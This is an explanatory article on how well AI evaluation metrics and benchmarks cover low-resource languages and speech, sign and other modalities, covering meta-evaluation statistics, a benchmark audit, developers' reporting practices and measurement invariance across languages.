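# Gaps in AI evaluation for low-resource languages and for speech, images, sound and sign

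## What a metric is, and three ways coverage can be missing

Automatic evaluation is the scoring of an AI system's output by a computer program instead of by human readers. Developers depend on it because human rating is slow and expensive, whereas a program can score thousands of translations in an afternoon. The scores appear in announcements of new models, on public leaderboards and in the documents used to decide whether to release a product. Many of these programs were developed around English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is true of several common ones, including BLEU, which counts the words a translation shares with a human version, and word error rate, which counts the mistakes in a transcript of speech. The paper warns that such scores can be poor measures of quality where words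 take many endings or spelling varies. The world has more than 7,000 languages, some of them signed, and AI systems now produce speech, images and video as well as text. Whether a score is valid for any of these depends on how it is produced.

### From test item to published score

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. (WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups compare translation systems on common material.) A system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" as "I don't speak Spanish!" The Italian sentence is a test item, and a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers is a benchmark. A correct translation written by a person, such as "We don't speak Italian", is a reference. The metric is the program that turns the system's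 output into a number, in this example 25%. Some metrics compare the output with a reference, while others use only the source sentence and the output.

A metric should be checked against human ratings. For most languages in 2025, WMT had a bilingual annotator mark the errors in a translation and then move a slider between 0 and 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. A metric is useful if it gives roughly the number the annotator would have chosen, or at least puts translations in the same order.

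Finally, the program scores every item and combines the results, usually by averaging, into one figure for the whole system. For example, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a system entered in the 2023 WMT contest as Online-A scored 0.837 for translation from English to German. COMET is a learned metric, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. A reader learns nothing from the 0.837 about the test items, the references or the people whose ratings were used in training.

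Any of these can be weak. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced references for only some language pairs, and said these would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) rated the quality of 50 reference pairs from the web-collected data they used, and the average was 2.94 out of 5. One supposed reference in Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers, was Chinese written in Latin letters.

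### Testing the metric against people

Meta-evaluation means testing the metric itself. According to *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), this requires the outputs of some systems, human judgments of those outputs, and the metric's scores for the same outputs. WMT has run such tests formally since 2007. Suppose annotators and a metric have both scored five translations (the figures are invented).

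| Translation | Human rating | Human rank | Metric score | Metric rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 35 | 4 | 0.52 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 0.58 | 4 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures how well the two orders match. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the last column and n is the number of translations. Here S is 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that the metric's order is almost no help in predicting the human one.

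The formula uses only ranks. The annotators scored A and B four points apart and D and E fifteen points apart, but swapping either pair lowers the correlation by the same amount. Pearson's correlation accounts for the size of the differences, but a single extreme score can distort it. Kendall's τ, also common in this literature, compares the order of every pair. The metric orders eight of the ten pairs as the annotators did and two the other way, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

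A sample of five proves little. Five translations can be ranked in 120 orders, 8 of which give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so a metric that ranked at random would do this well about once in fifteen tries. On real data, with many more translations, ρ tends to be lower. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) reported 0.441 as the best result to that date for translation involving 13 African languages. A high ρ within one language also doesn't show that the metric has measurement invariance, which means that a metric score of 0.8 represents the same quality in different languages.

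Researchers must also choose whether to rank single outputs or whole systems. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, describe the data as a grid, which can be pictured with a row for each translation system and a column for each source sentence. For single-output agreement (called segment-level in the literature), a researcher typically checks within a column whether the metric orders the competing translations of one sentence as people do. For system-level agreement, the researcher first averages the metric's scores and people's scores across each row, then compares the two resulting rankings of systems. Because errors can cancel out in the averages, a metric that scores one sentence far too high and the next far too low can still rank the systems correctly, as long as its mistakes do not favour one of them.

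A metric can do well on one kind of agreement and poorly on the other. In the 2025 WMT test, Lavie and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1, a large language model, to grade translations. It tied for first place at ranking systems but placed in the eighteenth group of tied metrics at ranking single outputs. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares the meaning of words in the output and the reference, came first on single outputs but only in the fourth group on systems. System-level agreement matters when choosing between two models, while agreement on single outputs matters when deciding whether a translated medical leaflet can be printed.

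System-level agreement is also easy to overrate, because there are often few systems to rank. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that most metrics ranked systems for Indian languages exactly as people did, and took this as a sign that the metrics are reliable. But every Kendall figure it gives for a single task is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, as one would expect if it compared only three systems. A random ordering of three systems matches the human ranking one time in six. Adjovi and colleagues, who also had human ratings for three systems per language, are more careful and treat their perfect correlation for Fongbe only as an indication of rank agreement.

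Single-output figures can mislead if a researcher pools all the cells of the grid instead of staying within columns, because a metric can then score higher just by detecting which sentences are hard to translate. DiIanni and Deutsch show this on English to German with a dummy metric whose only input is the source sentence. Its correlation with expert ratings was zero within columns, but its pooled Pearson correlation was 0.262, compared with 0.149 for BLEU.

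### What "low-resource" measures

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data (data to which people have added the right answers), however many people speak it. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) set out the usual measure in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes by counting labelled datasets in two large catalogues, those of the LDC and ELRA, and used the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate the amount of unlabelled text.

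| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

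The classes measure how much data a language has, not how many people speak it. Breton, with 210,000 speakers, and Kabyle, with 5.6 million, are both in class 1. Joshi and colleagues open with two unnamed official languages that have 29 million and 18 million speakers. One had two million Wikipedia articles and the other had 5,500. The classes cover only 2,485 languages, roughly a third of the world's total.

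They are also dated. The counts are from 2020 and exclude any dataset outside the two catalogues. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which reprints the classes, gives Slovene and Sinhala as examples of class 0, which is surprising for Slovene, the official language of a European Union state. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes replacing Wikipedia with Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages, as the measure of unlabelled text. The scheme is still in use because it has no successor, and Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted languages by it in October 2026.

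The term is used even more loosely outside the scheme. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 research papers and found that "low-resource" could refer to money and politics, a shortage of speakers or experts, missing data and tools, or a community's lack of say over the technology. Kreutzer and colleagues at one point sort European languages into high, medium and low resource by number of speakers, which puts Danish and Finnish in the low-resource group. It therefore helps to check what each author means before comparing claims about low-resource languages.

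A language's class is not enough to determine whether its metrics work. Bhojpuri is in class 1, yet WMT collected human ratings of English to Bhojpuri translations in 2025, while many tasks in languages with far more resources have no such ratings.

### Three gaps

Coverage can be missing in three ways. The most obvious is that nobody has assembled test items in the language, so there is nothing to score. Filling this gap can mean recording speech first. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes a corpus of 107 hours of transcribed speech in 40 languages of Bangladesh, and presents it as the foundation that speech recognition for those languages had lacked.

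In other cases the test items exist, but the metric cannot be used because something it needs is missing. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had no reference translations for Marathi, which ruled out every metric that compares output with a reference. A spoken language that people seldom write may have no agreed spelling, which makes it hard to count the wrong words in a transcript. Metrics that compare strings of words cannot score signing unless someone first turns it into text.

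The third gap is a lack of validation. Data and a metric both exist, but nobody has compared the metric's scores with ratings from people competent in that language or medium. A metric is validated when it has passed such a comparison in the language and task where it is used. This gap is the hardest to notice because the results table still shows a score, which looks no different from the German score beside it. Missing data or a missing metric would leave a blank.

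Learned metrics make this worse, since a neural network returns a number for any text it receives. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET empty English-to-German translations, and the average score was 0.335. When they submitted Ukrainian output as Russian, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. The experiment shows how COMET behaves on bad input, but it doesn't measure accuracy in neglected languages, because the languages tested are well studied.

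Fongbe is an example of the latter kind. It is not among the 100 languages used to train the network underlying COMET. When Adjovi and colleagues scored four systems translating into Fongbe, COMET ranked them in exactly the reverse of BLEU's order. COMET gave its highest score, 0.432, to the system with a BLEU of 0.53 out of 100, and its lowest, 0.356, to the system with a BLEU of 7.18, which native speakers also rated best. The human sample was small (three raters and 50 sentences), but anyone who used COMET alone would have picked the wrong system and seen no sign of a problem in the output. WMT planned to include the same version of COMET among its baselines for 2026.

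Comparing several metrics sometimes reveals that one is unreliable. For English to Bhojpuri translation, the WMT organisers found a correlation of −0.008 between the scores given by GPT-4.1 and by xCOMET, a relative of COMET, compared with 0.436 for Czech to German. At least one of the two must be unreliable for Bhojpuri. A high correlation would not have shown that both were reliable, though, because two metrics can share a weakness.

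A metric that has not been checked in a language may still work there. When *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared four metrics with human judgments, the learned metrics COMET and MetricX agreed best with people, although neither had been trained on human ratings of Esperanto translations. BLEU did little better than chance on translations from Spanish into Esperanto. Nobody could have known this without the comparison, and such comparisons can take a lot of human labor. *SSA-COMET* (2025) rests on more than 63,000 human annotations for 13 African language pairs. Suitable raters can also be scarce. Adjovi and colleagues recruited Fongbe speakers who rated their own speaking at 4.57 out of 5 and their writing at 2.

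Four cases show how the gaps fall in practice.

| Case | Test data | Metric that runs | Check against people | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German translation | Yes | Yes, many | Yes, in several WMT rounds | None of the three |
| Fongbe translation | Yes, of uneven quality | Yes | A first, small one | The check |
| Speech in a language seldom written | Rare | Only where a spelling is agreed | Very rare | The metric, often the data too |
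| Sign language output | For a few sign languages | Indirectly, by turning signing back into text | Rare | The check; for most sign languages, the data |

The first row covers only translation, so validating a metric there does not show that it works on German summaries or German speech. Passing also doesn't mean that the metric is good at everything. On the English to German data from 2024, DiIanni and Deutsch report that the best metric matched human judgment on 54.2% of pairs of competing translations, counting ties. A dummy metric that never received the translation, and so could only score every pair as a tie, matched 42.9%.

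## Which languages and tasks are tested

The most detailed recent count of missing test data is an audit that Uppadhyay and colleagues published in October 2026. They collected 51 multilingual benchmarks from the research literature, leaderboards and community repositories. Because 22 of these mix or reuse existing datasets, the same questions can appear in several benchmarks. To avoid double counting, the researchers split the benchmarks into 242 datasets and recorded which languages each one covers. They counted each dataset in each language as one row, so a reading test in Hindi, Thai and Zulu makes three rows. The audit has about 2,400 rows in 219 languages.

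A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the paper behind each benchmark and extracted the benchmark's datasets, its languages and how it was built. People then checked the results against the papers. The researchers took each language's family and script from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and its resource class from the scheme of Joshi and colleagues.

The audit's 51 benchmarks are a small selection; *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) drew on about forty times as many. The selection also leans towards India, where most of the audit's work took place. Judging by their names and descriptions, 15 of the benchmarks are for Indian languages, while AmericasNLI, a test of Indigenous American languages that the audit's paper cites, has no separate entry. The regional figures therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of benchmarks.

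### Wide but thin

Uppadhyay and colleagues describe the coverage as wide but thin. A few languages, including Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic, appear in 19 or more datasets, while many others appear in only one. The October paper gives inconsistent figures for how many appear in only one. Its abstract gives 36%, and its main text gives "48 of 219 languages (37%)", although 48 out of 219 is 22%.

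An April 2026 draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues explains most of this. In it, 82 languages (37%) appear in only one benchmark and 48 (22%) appear in only one dataset. The October version switched from counting benchmarks to counting datasets and seems to have kept the old percentage, so the share of languages with a single dataset is most likely 22%. The 36% matches neither count, and the paper doesn't explain it.

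When a language has only one dataset, its scores can't be checked against results from another. If that dataset is faulty, as the web-collected Fongbe translations were, the scores will be wrong.

The next table shows the audit's languages alongside the size of each class in the original scheme. The averages are calculated from the audit's charts.

| Class | Languages in the scheme | Languages in the audit | Rows | Rows per language | Share of rows for translation or classification |
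|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 67 | 178 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 1 Scraping-Bys | 222 | 76 | 641 | 8.4 | 31% |
| 2 Hopefuls | 19 | 17 | 347 | 20.4 | 28% |
| 3 Rising Stars | 28 | 28 | 486 | 17.4 | 21% |
| 4 Underdogs | 18 | 21 | 432 | 20.6 | 16% |
| 5 Winners | 7 | 10 | 360 | 36.0 | 16% |

Classes 0 and 1 supply 65% of the languages in the audit, but the tests for each language typically cover few tasks. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tests into 15 task categories. The median class 5 language has tests in 14 of them, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three, all from a single benchmark.

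That last figure makes coverage of class 2 look slightly worse than it is. The 17 languages in class 2 average 20 datasets each, about the same as class 4, though a few heavily tested languages may be raising the average. Coverage is thin mostly in classes 0 and 1, and thinnest in class 0.

The tasks also differ by class. In class 0, 29% of rows are translation and 25% are classification, such as deciding whether a product review is positive or negative. Coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each. In class 5, the largest category is mathematics and reasoning, at 11%, and no category falls below 2%. Someone who asks a chatbot in a class 0 language how to treat a burn relies on abilities that these tests hardly measure. A good translation score is some evidence that the model can read the question, but a poor guide to whether its advice is correct.

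Coverage is also limited by subject. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* found that news supplied 17% of test content and social media 13.3%, while healthcare and law were scarce. The audit's categories include speech but not images, video or signing, and it has no speech entries for any language of the Americas or Oceania.

### Safety tests

In the audit's regional chart, the rows that test safety or toxicity (whether a model helps with harmful requests or produces abusive language) add up to 104. The percentages by class imply a similar total, with about 25 rows in class 5 alone. The audit's text gives a total of only about 25, nearly all in better-resourced languages, but that figure probably describes only class 5.

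The lower total, 25, seems doubtful because *JailNewsBench* (2026), which tests whether users can trick a model into writing fake news, covers 22 languages by itself. That would leave only three rows for the other three safety benchmarks on the list combined.

The imbalance remains after the correction. Roughly four-fifths of the safety rows are in classes 3 to 5. The 143 languages in classes 0 and 1 have about eight safety rows between them, or a dozen at most, allowing for rounding in the chart. South Asia has 4 safety rows for 43 languages, while Europe has 51 for 45, even though the researchers searched most thoroughly for Indian benchmarks.

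A safety test can also be very narrow. *JailNewsBench* covers only deliberate attempts by users to produce fake news. If it is the only safety test in a language, the results don't show how the model would answer someone who mentions suicide.

### Families, scripts and regions

The 219 languages belong to 29 families, but 83 of the languages (38%) are Indo-European, the family of English, Hindi and Russian. The Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Zulu, is second with 39. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute nearly all of that family's coverage to benchmarks made specifically for Africa, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench. Austroasiatic, the family of Vietnamese and Khmer, has three languages in the audit, and Quechuan has two.

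Latin script is the most common, with 118 of the audit's 219 languages (54%). Arabic script follows with 16, Devanagari (used for Hindi) with 14 and Cyrillic with 13. The Ethiopic and Myanmar scripts have two languages each. The audit's chart gives the Latin share as 65%, which implies that only about 180 languages had a script on record. Script matters because language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and they split some scripts into many more tokens than others. Tests that are mostly in Latin script can miss errors this causes.

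| Region | Languages | Rows | Rows per language | Safety rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 8.8 | 18 |
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15.4 | 51 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 14.8 | 4 |
| Southeast Asia | 22 | 211 | 9.6 | 13 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 14 | 121 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 6.7 | 0 |
| East Asia | 6 | 133 | 22.2 | 13 |
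| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 |

(The table omits two languages that the audit files under "Eurasia".)

Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages in the audit, but they average little more than half as many rows each as European languages. The Americas, with 14 languages, appear to have the fewest rows per language. These are presumably Indigenous languages and creoles. Spanish cannot be among them, because its 19 or more datasets would leave too few rows for the other 13. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, and the audit found tests for two of them.

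### Languages, speakers and web pages

Ethnologue, the standard reference catalogue, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. The audit's 219 are about 3% of them.

Coverage is much higher when measured by speakers. The audit includes nearly every language in classes 2 to 5, which account for about 5.5 billion of the 7.5 billion speakers in the table by Joshi and colleagues. On this rough estimate, at least seven people in ten speak a language that appears in some test. The 3% figure is useful for judging whether AI works for the world's languages, and the 70% figure for estimating how many users have a language with any test at all.

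However, a large number of speakers doesn't guarantee attention. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers. English also has a disproportionate share of the high-quality text that developers use to build leading models, according to the longer World Bank study behind this analysis, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026).

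The World Bank concludes that models are often less accurate where the web has less text. That is plausible, but the August analysis counts web addresses and has no test scores. It can't replace an audit of tests, because the number of tests in a language may not match the amount of text. Swahili is among the most tested languages in the audit, and research groups working on African languages deliberately built many of those tests.

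Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, compared each language's number of speakers with the development effort it receives, measured by its number of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two numbers, using only languages with at least one model. The slope was 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers has on average only about twice as many models (10^0.312 ≈ 2.05). Speaker numbers accounted for about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304).

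The exceptions are large. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Chittagonian, spoken in Bangladesh, has 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million speakers.

The models on Hugging Face don't show which languages have tests, and Occhini and colleagues point out that a model there may not work well. But they also looked at benchmark coverage in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language technology, and found a similar concentration in a few languages.

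### What a count of languages leaves out

Evaluations can easily cover more languages without revealing much about any of them. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) is a reading test in more than 300 languages, with questions about Wikipedia articles written by a language model. Crowdworkers rated the fluency of the questions in 30 of the languages. Adding this benchmark to the audit, which doesn't list it, would raise the total from 219 languages to more than 300. But each added language would have only one dataset for one task, and in most of them no speaker would have rated the questions.

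*SIB-200* (2023) similarly tests only one task, sorting texts by topic, in more than 200 languages and dialects. Such datasets can reveal that a model fails completely in a language, but a good result is harder to interpret. A model might recognise from a few familiar names that an article is about sport and still be unable to write a paragraph that a speaker of the language would accept.

The choice of languages can also inflate models' scores. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, used machine translation to extend existing tests to 198 languages. Tests limited to the languages usually found in benchmarks overstated performance on low-resource languages by up to four points compared with the wider set. Machine-translated tests contain errors, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

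Tests of a language can also miss its dialects. Wu Chinese, spoken in Shanghai and the surrounding region, has about 80 million speakers, and Occhini and colleagues found 10 models for it. Chinese as a whole is one of the best-tested languages in the audit, but a test in standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, doesn't show how well a system understands spoken Wu. Similarly, many people class Chittagonian as a dialect of Bengali, so a developer who lists Bengali as covered may appear to have covered Chittagonian's 13 million speakers, although no one has tested a system on their speech.

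Even the totals depend on where researchers draw the line between a language and a variety. The audit has 10 languages in class 5 and 21 in class 4, while the scheme it borrows has only 7 and 18, most likely because some varieties of the same language were counted separately. Some benchmarks test dialects on purpose, and the audit's list includes one for India, INDIC-DIALECT. But in the published description of their data, the audit's researchers mention fields for script, family, task and resource class, and none for dialect.

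Language mixing is even harder to see in such a count, because each row in the audit belongs to one language and the totals don't show how many datasets contain mixed sentences. Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A Hindi speaker might type "Mujhe kal ka appointment cancel karna hai" (I need to cancel tomorrow's appointment), with two English words in a Hindi sentence and Latin letters throughout. A model could do well on a Hindi test in Devanagari and on an English test and still handle this message badly. A clinic or bank whose customers write this way therefore can't tell from high scores in both languages whether the model will understand them.

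### What developers report

Developers don't necessarily use the tests that exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, and eight were closed. They gave each release one point for each of five possible disclosures.

| Disclosure | All 23 releases | Open-weight | Closed |
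|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in the training data | 39% | 60% | 0% |
| At least one multilingual test | 65% | – | – |
| Which languages the developer tested | 52% | 73% | 12% |
| A method for detecting contamination | 17% | – | – |
| Results of a contamination check | 13% | 20% | 0% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.87 | 2.47 | 0.75 |

(A dash means that the paper's text gives no separate figure. Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data.)

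Eight of the 23 releases (35%) reported no multilingual test. Only one closed model's developer listed the languages it had tested. Releases that reported multilingual results covered few of the available benchmarks, and the three most popular, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four releases. More than half of the audit's rows are translations from English. Tests that speakers wrote in their own languages, such as MILU for India, avoid the problems that translation brings, but developers almost never used them.

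The scoring is generous because a single multilingual test in a handful of languages earns the same point as a thorough evaluation. But it may be harsh on companies that run tests without publishing them, since outsiders cannot distinguish them from companies that run no tests.

Only four of the 23 releases reported safety tests in several languages: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two Claude models are closed, so the general advantage of open-weight models in transparency doesn't extend to safety testing. Four cases are too few to conclude that closed models do better.

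The October paper repeats the release results from the April draft unchanged, so they cannot include any model released after April 2026. It is unclear whether developers have reported more since then. Outside testing can partly fill this gap, even for models whose developers have published no results. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) describes a public leaderboard that updates automatically and combines results for translation, question answering, mathematics and reasoning across many languages.

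## When the same score means different things in different languages

Scores on a multilingual leaderboard can be compared across languages only if they have measurement invariance. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of how to build and check tests of people's abilities and traits. *Lost in Translation* (2026) states that researchers can compare scores from two versions of a test only if both versions measure the same thing.

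### Validity, reliability and invariance

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas from psychometrics to computing. Many quantities of interest, such as a person's socioeconomic status, can't be observed directly. Such a quantity is called a construct, and translation quality is another example. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from something observable, such as income, and translation quality from something like the words a translation shares with a reference. These inferences always rest on assumptions.

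Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure (the construct). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, describes several ways to assess it. These include checking whether the test covers all the important aspects of the construct, and whether its scores agree with those of similar tests and only with those. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores on mathematics benchmarks should partly agree if they all measure mathematical reasoning.

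Reliability is a separate matter. Following Jacobs and Wallach, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines it as how stable scores are when the measurement is repeated.

Jacobs and Wallach's example of self-reported height helps to distinguish these ideas. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If a man always adds five centimetres, his reports are reliable but wrong. The reports also lack invariance, because a man and a woman of equal height will on average give different figures. But part of the gap between men's and women's reported heights is real, because men are taller on average.

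If a model scores 0.8 for translation into French and 0.6 for translation into Khmer, it may be worse at Khmer, or the metric may give Khmer translations lower scores than French translations of the same quality, or both. Rerunning the metric would produce the same two scores, so it wouldn't show what caused the difference.

Scores can mean different things in two languages even when the same program computes them. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages each claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn twice their real monthly income, and lose benefits. The rule was the same for everyone, but it miscalculated income for people with certain pay dates.

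### One pass mark in two languages

Suppose that a metric's score depends on quality in a straight line:

score = a + b × quality

Quality runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). The intercept, a, is the score of a worthless output, and b is how much the score rises as quality goes from 0 to 1. In this invented example, a is 0.20 and b is 0.70 in English, while in another language, L, a is 0.50 and b is 0.20.

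| True quality | Score in English | Score in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A pass mark of 0.55 requires a quality of (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.50 in English but only (0.55 − 0.50)/0.20 = 0.25 in L. A model could therefore score 0.55 in both languages while being half as good in L as in English.

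Compared with English, the metric is too generous to L when quality is below 0.60 and too harsh when it is above 0.60, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score in L wouldn't solve the problem. Even a perfect output in L would fail if the pass mark were 0.75, and a worthless one would pass if it were 0.45.

Scoring errors also distort the quality estimate more in L. An error of 0.05 in the score shifts the estimate by 0.05/0.70 ≈ 0.07 in English and by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 in L.

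The usual meta-evaluation would miss all of this. Apart from random error, scores rise in a straight line with quality in each language, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1. To find the problem, researchers would have to plot the metric's scores against human ratings in both languages and compare the lines. This comparison assumes that annotators in the two languages use the rating scale in the same way. If the annotators in L were stricter, the lines would differ even if the metric treated both languages alike.

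*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) offers some evidence that scores shift between languages in practice. It tested language models prompted to act as judges, as well as reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. Every evaluator's average score differed significantly between languages. For Greek, four reward models scored chat answers 1.23 standardized units above their own averages and safety answers 0.69 below. This suggests that correcting scores for a language may help on one task and make scores on another worse. However, averages alone can't distinguish a shifted scale from a real difference in the answers.

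### Ranking, comparing and passing

Imperfect metrics are easiest to defend when they are used to rank systems within one language, which is the least demanding use of a score. A metric can be wrong about the level of quality in every language and still rank the systems correctly, which is all that someone choosing between two translation models needs. In the example, the order in L is correct as long as b is positive and random error is small.

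This works only if the same line applies to every system. If the metric gives higher scores for one system's habits, such as longer sentences or a particular spelling, that system can outscore a better one. The score must also rise with quality, and COMET's scores for Fongbe suggest that this is not guaranteed in a language where the metric hasn't been tested.

The score gap between the systems also has to be large compared with the random error. Suppose two systems differ in quality by 0.10, which makes a score difference of 0.07 in English and 0.02 in language L. If the random error in that difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the metric will put the systems in the wrong order about once in 4,000 tries in English and about once in six in L. More test items would reduce the part of this error that comes from the choice of items.

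A correct ranking in English may also not carry over to another language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models political tests in several languages and compared all ten pairs of models on each political scale. Between 40% and 50% of the pairs switched order relative to English. Two unrelated orders would disagree on half, so the English order was a poor guide to the order in the other languages. Some of the models were nearly tied, so part of the switching may be due to chance. A model's political answers may also actually change with the language, in which case the test is not at fault.

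Scores that rank models correctly within each language may still not be comparable between languages. If b is the same in both languages but a is not, we can compare gaps between models, such as whether one model's lead over another is larger in English than in L. We can conclude that a model is better in one language than in the other only if a is also the same. In the example, both a and b differ between the languages. A model with a quality of 0.50 in both scores 0.55 in English and 0.60 in L, so a reader would wrongly conclude that it is better in L.

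Applying one pass mark to all languages is even more demanding. Scores must be comparable and about equally precise near the mark. A mark of 0.62 happens to correspond to the same quality, 0.60, in both languages. But if scores can be off by up to 0.05 either way, a system with quality anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.67 could pass or fail in English, while in L the range is 0.35 to 0.85. The mark must also represent acceptable quality in each language. If the developer chose it because English readers were satisfied with outputs above it, someone still has to check whether readers of L are too.

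### Finding the cause of a gap

When a benchmark consists of many separate questions, researchers can look for the ones that work differently in different languages. A question shows differential item functioning if test takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To find such questions, researchers usually match test takers from the groups by total score and then compare how often they answer each question correctly.

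Suppose 40 models answer about 60% of the questions correctly on the English version of a test, and 40 models do equally well on the version in L. On one arithmetic problem, 30 of the 40 succeed in English, so the odds of success are 30 to 10, or 3. In L, 20 succeed, so the odds are 20 to 20, or 1. The ratio of the odds is 3, but it would be close to 1 if the problem worked the same way in both languages. Researchers repeat this calculation at other levels of total score and combine the ratios. A speaker of L might then check the problem and find that the translator had turned "a dozen" into "ten".

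Someone has to check the flagged questions, because the statistic can't distinguish a mistranslation from a question that is harder for a good reason. The procedure also misses any problem that affects all questions equally. If poor translation made every question in L harder to the same degree, total scores in L would fall too, and no question would stand out among models matched on those totals. Samples are also small. Thousands of people may take a school examination, but far fewer language models are available, and many learned from the same data.

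A simpler check is to measure how much scores change when the language stays the same. *Lost in Translation*, which studies tests of social bias, calls this the noise floor. If rewording an English test changes a model's score by three points, a three-point gap between English and another language is no evidence of a difference between the languages.

Other researchers design the test so that the metric cannot cause the gap in scores between languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) changes only the language of the passage a model reads, and keeps the question, the reference answer and the scoring method the same. *M-GATE* (2026) has a model translate English sentences into another language and back, so that the judges always compare English with English. These designs make comparisons between languages more credible by avoiding the need to score text in the language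 being tested. However, a model that writes that language clumsily might still do well on the round trip if it can interpret its own output.

### Perplexity and the problem of units

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It requires no references or annotators, which makes it attractive for languages that have neither, but it is one of the hardest scores to compare between languages.

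A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", one looks up the probability that the model assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the text. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is called the loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

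perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ))

A perplexity of 16 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens.

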